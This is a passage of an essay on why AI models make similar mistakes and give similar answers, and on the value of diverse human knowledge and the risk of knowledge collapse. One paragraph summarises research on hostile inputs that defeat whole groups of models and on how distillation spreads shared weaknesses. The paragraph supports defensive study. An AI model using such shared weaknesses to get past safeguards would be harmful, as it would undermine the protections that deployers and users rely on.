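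All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen's best estimate of this rate from the correlations between pairs of models was about 2.3 percent. Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each also misses a different one of the other three. In another case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair misses each of the other three questions. In both cases, each model misses two questions and each pair has one miss in common, but all three models miss the same question only in the first case.

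When every model gets a question wrong, neither a vote among them nor a system that picks the best model for each question can help. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, because with enough models guessing, one is likely to hit the right option. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 people. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of the models would have been right about 94 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model, and the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent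 judges. The test included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Agreement among the nine models in Kohli's study was still a useful sign of accuracy. Their vote was right 91 percent of the time when all nine agreed and, calculated from the same figures, about 63 percent of the time when they didn't. An office could have a person review cases where the models disagree, but it would still miss the roughly one in eleven unanimous answers that were wrong.

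In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote can lose to the best model because of these shared errors, but also because an equal vote counts the weakest model as much as the strongest. Still, a customer may not know in advance which model is best.

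### Similar ideas when no answer is wrong

A customer who wants fresh ideas may also gain little from a second supplier. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

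*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores sound more alarming than they are. The original study compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. But answers to the same request naturally share a subject and a style. Two such answers typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

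A smaller effect remained despite this criticism. Pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the river appeared in 80.5 percent of the models' metaphors about time.

It isn't clear that people would give more varied answers, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human writers but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. They found that rewording the request helped somewhat. Asking for startling imagery, for example, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent, though it didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas. Changing the request may therefore be an easier way to reduce some of the sameness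 than changing the supplier.

### Why models end up alike

AI companies train their models on overlapping data, with similar designs and methods. Many also use distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Jiang and colleagues suspect that shared data and text written by other models explain some of the similarity, but they can't be sure because companies keep their training details secret.

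Distillation is easier to study, because researchers can compare the same models before and after it. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for hostile inputs, which are designed to make a model misbehave. Its measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of different hostile inputs that would together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. If a single input defeats all ten models in a group, the score is 0.1, and if each model requires its own, the score is 1. A low score means that the models share weaknesses.

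In a group of eight models from five companies, it took an average of 5.4 inputs to defeat them all. The average fell to 4.1 after the models had trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus. In a group of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

The numbers could fall only because each model became easier to defeat. In a third group, of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent, but the group's score for defeating 85 percent of the models fell by 15 percent. This supports the idea that a common teacher gives models common weaknesses. Comparing these models with ones that each learned from a different teacher would show more directly how much of the fall comes from sharing a teacher. Weaknesses to hostile inputs may also follow a different pattern from ordinary mistakes.

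### How the baseline changes the verdict

Whether errors look correlated depends on how often one would expect independent models to fail together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that a reasonable change in this baseline can remove most of the correlation or even make it negative. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan also helped develop the model of two firms sharing a hiring algorithm.

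Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both get the 60 easy ones right, and each has an even chance of getting each of the 40 hard ones wrong. Each model therefore misses about 20 questions. Suppose that ten of these are questions both models miss.

If two models each miss 20 of 100 questions, all among the 40 hard ones, and have ten misses in common, whether their errors look independent depends on the baseline. If the baseline considers only accuracy, each model has a 20 percent chance of missing any question, so independent models should both miss four. With ten shared misses, the correlation is 0.375. If the baseline also allows for difficulty, independent models should both miss a quarter of the 40 hard questions, which is ten, so the errors look independent. With eight shared misses, the correlation would be positive under the first baseline and negative under the second.

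Jo and colleagues reanalysed the multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for how hard each question was. Much of the correlation disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the adjustment can hide the shared failure.

They demonstrated this with 40 programs of one type, called random forests, that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed only these programs, the errors seemed unrelated, but adding other types of program, which made different mistakes, revealed the correlation among the random forests. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

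Kohli partly avoided this problem by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would achieve, or 14 percent with a finer scale. Difficulty itself could explain more, because the questions that are hard for models may not be the ones that divide people. Jo and colleagues also found that, in the larger of the two sets of models, some clustering by developer and model family remained after they allowed for difficulty.

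The reason two models fail on the same questions matters little to a customer who wants the second to catch the first one's errors. In the example, the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, whichever baseline is right. The reason matters more for choosing a remedy. If the models fail together because they learned from the same data, one trained on different data could help. If they fail together because the questions are hard, the customer needs a better model or another source of information.

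### Which differences help

Using models from different companies seems to make their errors only slightly more independent, since Kim and colleagues and Chen found small gaps between same-company and cross-company pairs. The evidence on whether different architectures help is mixed. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' two sets of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often if they shared a base architecture. But Goel and colleagues concluded that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, may not be enough to make models' errors more varied.

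Differences in training look more promising. Evidence beyond the distillation results comes from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who compared three groups of simple programs that recognised handwritten digits. The programs in the first group differed only in their random starting values. Those in the second also differed in their training data and methods, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. Under the strictest limit on how much an attacker could alter an image, the third group shared far fewer weaknesses than the other two. This shows that variety can help, but not how much each difference contributes, and recognising digits is a much simpler task than answering questions.

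There is less evidence that models built for different purposes fail differently. Jo and colleagues found that the clusters in their data corresponded more closely to the models' origins than to specialisation in areas such as maths or reading. The Gradient Institute recommends combining AI judges with human review and rule-based checks. That seems sensible, but comparisons between language models can't show how well it works.

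Choosing a weaker model just because it makes different mistakes can lead to worse decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real CVs. The firms made the best hires when each used one of five recent models from different companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

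A hospital choosing a second model could test both candidates on its own past cases and count how many they both get wrong. It would learn more from this than from the makers' names, but it would need many cases. Even with 330 maths problems, Chen could only say that the true rate at which all 67 models fail together was probably between 3 and 8 percent.

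## What diverse knowledge is worth

When every AI model gets the same question wrong, a user needs a source whose knowledge came from elsewhere, such as a person with practical experience or a community with its own traditions. Maintaining such sources takes money and effort, so the reasons for doing it matter. These sources may help people find the truth now, or preserve knowledge that seems useless but may be needed if circumstances change. The knowledge may also matter to the people who hold it, whether or not anyone else needs it. These reasons often support different policies.

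### Counting views

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) divides diversity into variety (the number of types), balance (how evenly things are spread among them) and disparity (how different the types are). Stirling considers twenty kinds of beetle less diverse than a smaller number of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. With knowledge, the types might be claims, methods or skills, all called "views" here.

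One formula combines variety and balance:

effective number of views = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the community that uses view *i*. The effective number of views is *K* when *K* views have equal shares, and lower when the shares are unequal.

Suppose two communities of 1,000 engineers each know ten methods for the same job. In the even community, 100 engineers use each method. In the lopsided one, 910 use one method and ten use each of the other nine.

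| | Even community | Lopsided community |
|---|---|---|
| Number of methods | 10 | 10 |
| Effective number, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 10 | 1.65 |
| 1 / (sum of squared shares) | 10 | 1.21 |

The last row uses the same calculation that gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms in a concentrated market. All three measures belong to one family, the Hill numbers, and *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that they differ in how sensitive they are to rare types. The figure of 1.65 is a good guide to how varied the engineers' everyday work is, but the plain count of ten may be more useful for insurance, because the lopsided community could still revive any of the nine rare methods if it had to.

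Diversity is harder to measure from a sample, because rare views take longer to find. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to claims in AI-written text. They point out that equally large samples can make a varied source look too similar to a narrow one. To correct for this, they use the number of claims that appear only once or twice to estimate how much of each source they have seen, then trim the samples to the same level of completeness.

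None of the Hill numbers accounts for disparity. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) shows how much this can matter. Three industries of equal size, each employing equal numbers of people in three occupations, count as three distinct industries if they have no occupations in common, but as only 2.08 if they all share one. In American census data, the effective number of industries grew from 10 in 1850 to around 80 in 1960. But van Dam's measure of diversity, which adjusts for overlapping occupations, declined steadily from 1900. A research field could similarly gain new schools of thought while its members came to rely on the same few methods.

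Someone still has to decide which differences count. Stirling doubts that any single index could work for every purpose, and warns that people sometimes praise an option they favour as "diverse" when diversity is a property of the whole mix.

### When a spread of guesses helps

A result called the diversity prediction theorem gives one precise sense in which differences between people improve accuracy. Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, summarises it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". In full, if several people estimate a number and someone averages their estimates, then

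squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. To prove it, split each person's error into two parts: the distance from their estimate to the group's average, and the distance from that average to the truth. When the errors are squared and added up, the cross terms cancel, because the estimates' distances above and below their own average sum to zero.

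Suppose the true value is 100, and three groups of three people try to forecast it.

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 102, 114 | 102 | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 90, 102, 150 | 114 | 868 | 672 | 196 |

The first two groups have equally accurate members, as measured by average squared error, but the first group's average is much closer to the truth because its members' errors partly cancel. The third group is the same as the first except that one member guessed 150 instead of 114. This increases the spread sevenfold but increases the individual errors even more, so the group's average gets worse.

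A larger spread therefore helps only at a given level of individual accuracy. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) criticises Page for saying in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. The third group is a counterexample to that claim, although Romaniega notes that Page describes the theorem correctly elsewhere.

Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging because they reduce the spread of the forecasts. A new forecaster with different evidence may therefore help much more than one who shares the others' mistakes, but only if they are reasonably accurate.

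### Combining methods

People can also help each other by taking over where someone else gets stuck. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefit of diversity in problem solving to people combining their different tools in this way.

In Romaniega's example, a problem has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, from worst to best. Ana can improve A to B and C to D, but gets stuck at B. Ben can improve only B to C. Ana is the better problem solver on average, but two people with her skills would still get stuck at B, while Ana and Ben together always reach D.

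Lu Hong and Scott Page made a much stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a team chosen at random from a varied pool of capable problem solvers did better than a team of the best individuals. Their main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues later repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019).

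In the simulation, 2,000 possible answers lie around a circle, each with a random score from 1 to 100. Each problem solver has three step lengths, such as 4, 7 and 12. They try each step in turn, move whenever it leads to a higher score, and stop when none of the three does. The next team member continues from there, and the team finishes when nobody can improve the answer. In Grim and colleagues' version, teams of nine random problem solvers averaged 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals. The random team did better in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs.

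Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group of problem solvers will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals chosen from a much larger pool. The theorem assumes that no problem solver ever makes an answer worse, that each one sometimes gets stuck, that somebody can improve any answer short of the best, and that one problem solver is the best on average.

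The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this follows almost immediately from the assumptions. In Thompson's illustration, there are six types of problem solver, with unlimited copies of each. A random group of 50, chosen by rolling a die 50 times, has a better than 99.9 percent chance of including all six types. A second group, made up of the best 50 from 10,000 rolls, will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best type. The first group wins because it contains the best problem solver and all the others. An employer can't hire 50 copies of one person, so the theorem gives little guidance about hiring.

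Thompson also pointed out that the theorem needs a missing condition to rule out ties between answers. Kuehn replies in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that Thompson's criticisms are wrong, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in the discussion of randomness. Adding the missing condition repairs the proof but doesn't make the theorem more relevant to ordinary teams.

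Thompson thought the random teams in the simulation won because they were random, since teams built to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random team. But Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares step lengths position by position, so it treats a problem solver with the steps 1, 2, 3 and another with 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though they have the same three tools. Grim and colleagues instead chose teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams did significantly better than random ones. Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, also defends diversity as the explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Their reply seems right about the simulation, and it shows why a measure of disparity has to track differences that matter for the task.

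Even so, we can learn little about experts from the simulation. Because the scores are random, a method that works well on one problem is no more likely than any other to work on the next, so the "best" individuals are mostly lucky. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring answers similar scores, skill carried over from one problem to another, and teams of the best individuals did slightly better than random teams, by 0.760 to 0.756 in one case. With more step lengths to choose from, random teams could again do better.

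Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that these models can't reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability. Ana and Ben's example supports the more modest claim that someone who has a skill the team lacks can be worth more to it than a second copy of its best member.

### How quickly a community should agree

Groups can lose useful differences simply by sharing information. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) models scientists choosing between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Those who think the new method is probably better try it, share the results with their contacts, and update their beliefs. If everyone comes to favour the old method, nobody tests the new one again.

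For example, suppose the old treatment works for 50 percent of patients, and the new one works for either 60 or 40 percent. A doctor who thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the new treatment is better tries it on ten patients, and only four recover. By Bayes' rule, the doctor's confidence should fall to 35 percent, so the doctor should stop using the treatment. A colleague who started at 65 percent and hears the result should now be 45 percent confident and should stop using it too. Yet even if the new treatment works for 60 percent of patients, there is a 17 percent chance that four or fewer out of ten will recover.

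If all the doctors hear about these ten patients at once, they may all give up because of the bad luck. If each doctor talks to only two others, some may keep testing long enough to discover that the treatment works. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups reached the truth more often than fully connected groups, but took longer to agree.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the hypothesis that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren successfully revived it in the 1980s. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists can keep an idea alive even when everyone communicates. But if they also communicate little, they may keep disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter.

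Sparse communication helps in fewer cases than it first seemed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the model's settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found a clear advantage only for hard problems, where the two methods were nearly equally good, each scientist collected little data, and the group was small. Outside that range, well-connected groups were faster and about as reliable. In the doctors' example, if each doctor tested the better treatment on 1,000 patients instead of ten, the chance that fewer than half would recover would be below one in a billion, so there would be few misleading results for sparse communication to contain.

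Other models suggest that the arrangement of contacts matters as well as their number. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups whose members differed in ability or in knowledge. Mixing people of different abilities always worked best, but grouping people with similar knowledge worked better in the long run because it preserved the differences between clusters. But Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, cite simulations in which groups do worse once their members differ so much that they stop learning from each other, though Hodel and West don't believe anyone has ever reached that limit.

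### A false minority view

Suppose 90 percent of a country's doctors know that antibiotics don't work against flu, and 10 percent believe they do. The effective number of views is 1.38. If the mistaken doctors learn the truth, the number falls to 1, and their patients are better off. On a settled question like this, a higher number can simply mean that more people are wrong.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only valid answers. For example, mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. All of them are valid, and a student who learns several gains techniques to use elsewhere. The belief that antibiotics cure flu is false, so by this standard it adds nothing to diversity.

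It is hard to decide which views are valid while a question is still open. A panel of ulcer specialists in 1960 might have excluded the bacterial theory, which was correct. Hodel and West give a case where the dominant view was false. Doctors long treated sickle cell disease as if it affected only Black Americans, which encouraged discrimination and reduced treatment options for everyone with the disease.

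A reasonable compromise is to judge a minority view by whether anyone can still learn something from testing it. The bacterial theory led to experiments that could have succeeded or failed. The theory that antibiotics cure flu has already failed, so a community should keep a record of why, but needn't keep doctors who practise it.

### A craft that six people know

Suppose that only six people in a region of a million know how to make a certain kind of brick. If they all gave up the craft, the region would lose the method completely, but its effective number of building methods would fall by less than 0.01 percent.

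This has already happened to at least one technique. Aeon's *Holes in the web* describes how Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives natural building methods in India, could not learn to make a limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew how had died.

Preserving a rare craft is mainly a form of insurance. Suppose there is a one-in-fifty chance that a region will need bricks made by such a craft in the next 20 years, perhaps because cement becomes scarce, and that having them would then be worth €5 million. Ignoring interest, the craft's expected value as insurance is €100,000. But if engineers could quickly reinvent it for €200,000, preserving it would save only that cost, and its expected value would be €4,000. Rare knowledge is most valuable as insurance when it would be slow or impossible to recover.

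The number of practitioners can also give a false sense of security. Six elderly people in the same village may all stop working within a few years, or a single flood might destroy all their kilns. Two young apprentices in another town could protect the craft better than another six retired masters. Stirling warns that diversity usually means supporting options that seem worse at present and giving up some benefits of scale and standardisation. The region might reasonably pay for the apprentices without asking builders to use the bricks everywhere.

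### Knowledge that is mostly spoken

A measure based on documents misses whatever nobody has written down. Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 300 billion web pages that developers use to train AI, contains little text in some widely spoken languages. Aeon reports that about 7.5 percent of the world's people speak Hindi, but it makes up 0.2 percent of the archive. Tamil, which has more than 86 million speakers, makes up 0.04 percent, while English makes up 44 percent.

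These shares measure languages, not knowledge, and much of what Hindi speakers know is also available in English. But some knowledge may exist in only one language. Aeon cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, in which more than 75 percent of 12,495 plant uses were unique to one local language. If such a language disappears before anyone records its unique plant uses, a count of written sources won't show the loss, because it never included them.

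The study counted uses that people reported, not treatments that had passed clinical trials. Aeon's essayist describes a father whose tumour disappeared after he took a traditional herbal oil, but still finds it hard to believe that the oil worked. One recovery isn't enough to establish whether it did. A remedy that only one community knows may be a useful lead for researchers, but it may also be ineffective or dangerous.

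Other oral knowledge is easier to check. In Bengaluru, the Neeruganti community managed a chain of connected lakes for centuries, controlling the flow and advising farmers on what to plant. Dams and boreholes later replaced much of this system. The city now has both floods and water shortages, and people restoring the lakes ask Neeruganti elders for advice. Their knowledge is useful again because circumstances changed, though it will need adapting to a much larger city.

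Outsiders could preserve some of this insurance by recording the elders, but that wouldn't necessarily help the Neeruganti themselves. *Pressing Matters* (Ramsoomair, 2025) draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of two ways people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to give someone too little credibility. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts they need to understand or explain what is happening to them. One of Fricker's examples is women who were sexually harassed before there was a common term for it.

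These harms matter even if nobody else would have learned anything useful. Ramsoomair also argues that people on the margins of a society can be better at noticing where its usual ideas don't fit, but accepts that a different perspective doesn't guarantee truth. A community can therefore have a good claim to be heard, and to keep teaching in its own language, without proving that all its beliefs are correct.

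Outsiders' interests may also conflict with the community's. A database of plant remedies could help a drug company long after the last speaker of the community's language has died. The speakers might prefer to spend the database money on a school, and might not want the remedies published.

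## Whether AI narrows what people know and say

A community can lose rare knowledge without anyone trying to suppress it. Some fear that AI will cause such a loss, known as knowledge collapse, through a series of choices that are each sensible on their own. Someone with a question asks a chatbot because it is quicker than searching. The chatbot tends to give a common answer, since common answers dominate the text it learned from. The person never comes across the rarer answers, so anything they write on the subject repeats the common one. That leaves fewer of the rarer answers for the next person to find and the next model to train on.

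Whether rare answers become scarcer or vanish depends on where people who don't rely on AI get their knowledge. Suppose 10 percent of articles on repairing old walls recommend lime mortar, and a chatbot recommends it only 40 percent as often as the articles it trained on. In each new round of articles, half the writers rely on the chatbot, which then trains on that round. If the other writers are builders who keep recommending lime 10 percent of the time, its share levels off at 6.25 percent. If they learn only from the previous round of articles, its share shrinks by 30 percent each round and is below 0.3 percent after ten rounds.

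### Cheap answers from the middle

Peterson (2024) named and simulated the idea in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. In the simulation, knowledge is a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each round, each of 25 people chooses to pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or learn nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People profit from samples that bring public knowledge closer to the true curve, so they have some reason to look for neglected ideas.

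Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the true curve on a scale from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no overlap. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as other samples, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson's main result is that public knowledge was 2.3 times further from the truth with the 20 percent discount than with no discount.

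That number depends heavily on the settings. The AI samples leave out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is over 40 percent of the curve. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, so that only the rarest ideas were missing, the effect was minimal. The damage was also somewhat smaller when people quickly learned how valuable rare ideas had become.

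Public knowledge kept deteriorating only if new generations arrived and assumed the surviving ideas were the only ones. Otherwise, it lost the ideas that the AI left out but got no worse after that. Peterson suggests that a "generation" doesn't have to mean new people and could be one link in a chain, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that people edited with AI.

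### When learning stops paying

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) considers whether AI could make people give up learning. Its model separates general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can afford. A good decision needs both. People who study investing learn about both at once, and some of what they learn reaches others, perhaps through an answer on a forum. But they study for their own benefit, so if an AI tells them which fund suits them, they have less reason to study, and the community loses what they would have contributed.

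General knowledge also goes out of date, so a community has to keep learning just to stay where it is. If *X* measures how precise its general knowledge is, *L* is what its members add in one period, and *c* is how much the world changes before the next, then

1 / (next *X*) = 1 / (*X* + *L*) + *c*

Suppose *X* is 10 and *c* is 0.05. If people add 10 units of learning, *X* stays at 10, because 1/(10 + 10) + 0.05 = 1/10. If AI halves their learning to 5 units and nothing else changes, the community's knowledge, *X*, gradually falls to about 7.8 but doesn't collapse.

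General knowledge can collapse because people benefit more from studying their own situation when general knowledge is good. As it falls, they study less, so it falls further. Whether it reaches zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the benefit shrinks. Once general knowledge is very scarce, reducing it to a quarter halves the benefit of studying. Maintaining what remains then takes only a sixteenth of the effort, since there is less to go out of date. If each 1 percent fall in the benefit cuts effort by about 4 percent, halving the benefit cuts effort to a sixteenth, which is just enough. If people respond more strongly than that, scarce knowledge falls to zero.

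With a weaker response, more accurate AI advice still reduces general knowledge, but a community that has lost most of its knowledge can recover. With a stronger response, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it until the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, beyond which every community loses all of it. In both cases, Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate advice can make people better off, while very accurate advice eventually makes them worse off.

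They don't estimate how strongly real people respond, and 4 to 1 seems high, because a 10 percent fall in the reward for learning would then cut effort by about a third. The response should be weaker in professions such as medicine, where trainees must study for years regardless of what AI can do.

The model also assumes that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge. This looks too strong, since patients benefit from prescriptions they don't understand. In its basic form, the model further assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. If AI does make some discoveries by itself, as it can in mathematics, where a computer can check the proofs, general knowledge settles at a low level instead of collapsing to zero.

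Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are all alike and that its generations never overlap. This matters because a few people who would study anyway, out of curiosity or to teach their grandchildren, would add some learning in every period, which has the same effect in the equation as AI making discoveries.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might suspend personalised AI advice for a time and then permanently limit its accuracy. That would make some people's decisions worse today to prevent a spiral that nobody has observed. Improving how people share what they learn is easier to defend, because it always helps in the model. The Stone Center's summary of the research, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples.

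*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when a single global AI system replaces specialised ones, each trained on local or topic-specific data. In this model, the change makes people worse at learning about at least one aspect of the world.

### How varied AI answers are

The claim that AI gives a narrower range of answers than other sources is the easiest part of the chain to test. Wright and colleagues tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked each model about 155 topics in 200 ways. Thirty of the topics were general, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. Software then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. For comparison, Wright and colleagues did the same with the top 40 Google results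 for each topic.

Of the models, GPT-5 gave the most varied answers, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. The search results had 3,110, or 18.7 percent more, and the true gap is probably larger because the search samples were less complete. But answers became more varied over time in every model family except Qwen, which is the opposite of what a continuing collapse would produce. The largest increases were in Gemma 3 and GPT-5.

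Models gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. On average, it raised the effective number of claims by about 70 percent, from 940 to 1,596. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more. Some of the smaller models' extra variety may also be mistakes, because the measure counts false claims along with true ones.

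Topics connected with the United States gained more from retrieval than those from many other countries, and the gain was generally larger where the search results were more varied. Wright and colleagues also compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the answers contained a significantly wider range of claims from the English pages than from the local-language pages. The reverse was not true for any country. Someone who asks in English about an event in another country may therefore learn mostly how English speakers describe it.

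These comparisons don't show that an individual learns less from a chatbot than from a search engine. Few people read 40 search results, and nobody asks the same question in 200 ways. Someone who would otherwise have read one page, or nothing, may come across more unfamiliar claims in an AI answer based on several pages. This can happen even if users as a group see a narrower range of claims than they would by searching.

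Retrieval helps only while the retrieved pages remain varied. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which a model's answers collapsed when the documents it retrieved repeated its own answers. Filtering out AI-written text might not prevent this. A journalist could ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made, then write an article about them unaided. The article would contain no AI-written text to detect, but it would still feed the model's choices back to it. The paper notes that writers who rely on the same top Google results have a similar effect, although AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

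### Models trained on other models' text

AI-written text can also narrow later models if developers train on it. Hodel and West tested whether using more models slows this narrowing. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. The trained models then wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and shared out again for the next round. They ran ten rounds, each time measuring how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text.

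A single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly, because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, and then improved. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the best average performance. In the first version of their paper, Hodel and West therefore concluded that more diversity helps up to an optimal level and does harm beyond it.

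Hodel and West's second version shows that the best number of models grows with the number of rounds. In the original experiment, one model was best over the first two or three rounds and four were best over ten. The best number was still rising when they extended one of the tests to 20 rounds. When they used a model nearly three times as large, the best number over ten rounds was 16, the most they tried. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with real text reduced the damage but hardly changed the best number of models.

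Neither four nor 16 should be taken as the right number of AI models for the world, because current models are thousands of times larger than the ones tested and companies don't divide one fixed stock of text among themselves. The explanation that Hodel and West propose may apply more widely. A model gains little from text that closely resembles what it already produces, but the same text can be useful to a model trained on different data. If so, rival models with largely overlapping training data would offer each other less protection than the same number of models trained on more varied data.

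### Scientists who use AI

Science offers a longer record of the effects of adopting AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that relied on AI. They then placed papers on a mathematical map, with similar topics close together, and measured how widely samples of AI and non-AI papers were spread across it.

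The AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a sign that researchers are crowding around popular problems. Yet scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Each scientist therefore has a good reason to use AI, even if the field would benefit from research on a wider range of problems.

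The paper's abstract describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but the comparison doesn't establish that. AI papers make up only 0.75 percent of the total. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, the overall range of topics didn't shrink. AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, but papers that use any specialised tool, such as a telescope, would probably cluster too. The claim would be more convincing with evidence that scientists who adopted AI then abandoned subjects with little data. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

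One of Hao and colleagues' results is evidence against narrowing. The papers that cite a typical AI paper cover a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than those that cite a typical non-AI paper, so AI research may be useful in more areas. Most of the evidence also concerns older AI methods, such as image classifiers. The results for the generative AI period, which they date from 2023, are similar but preliminary.

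### The decline of Stack Overflow

One sign that people are adding less to the public record is the decline of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions. PPC Land reports that the site received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, down 99 percent from its 2014 peak. The monthly number fell by 81.5 percent between December 2024 and December 2025.

AI can't have caused the whole decline. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* uses official counts to show that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI. Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderators, and that the site's focus on a limited number of "high-quality" questions makes it hard to attract newcomers. The site may also need fewer new questions because it already has about 24 million.

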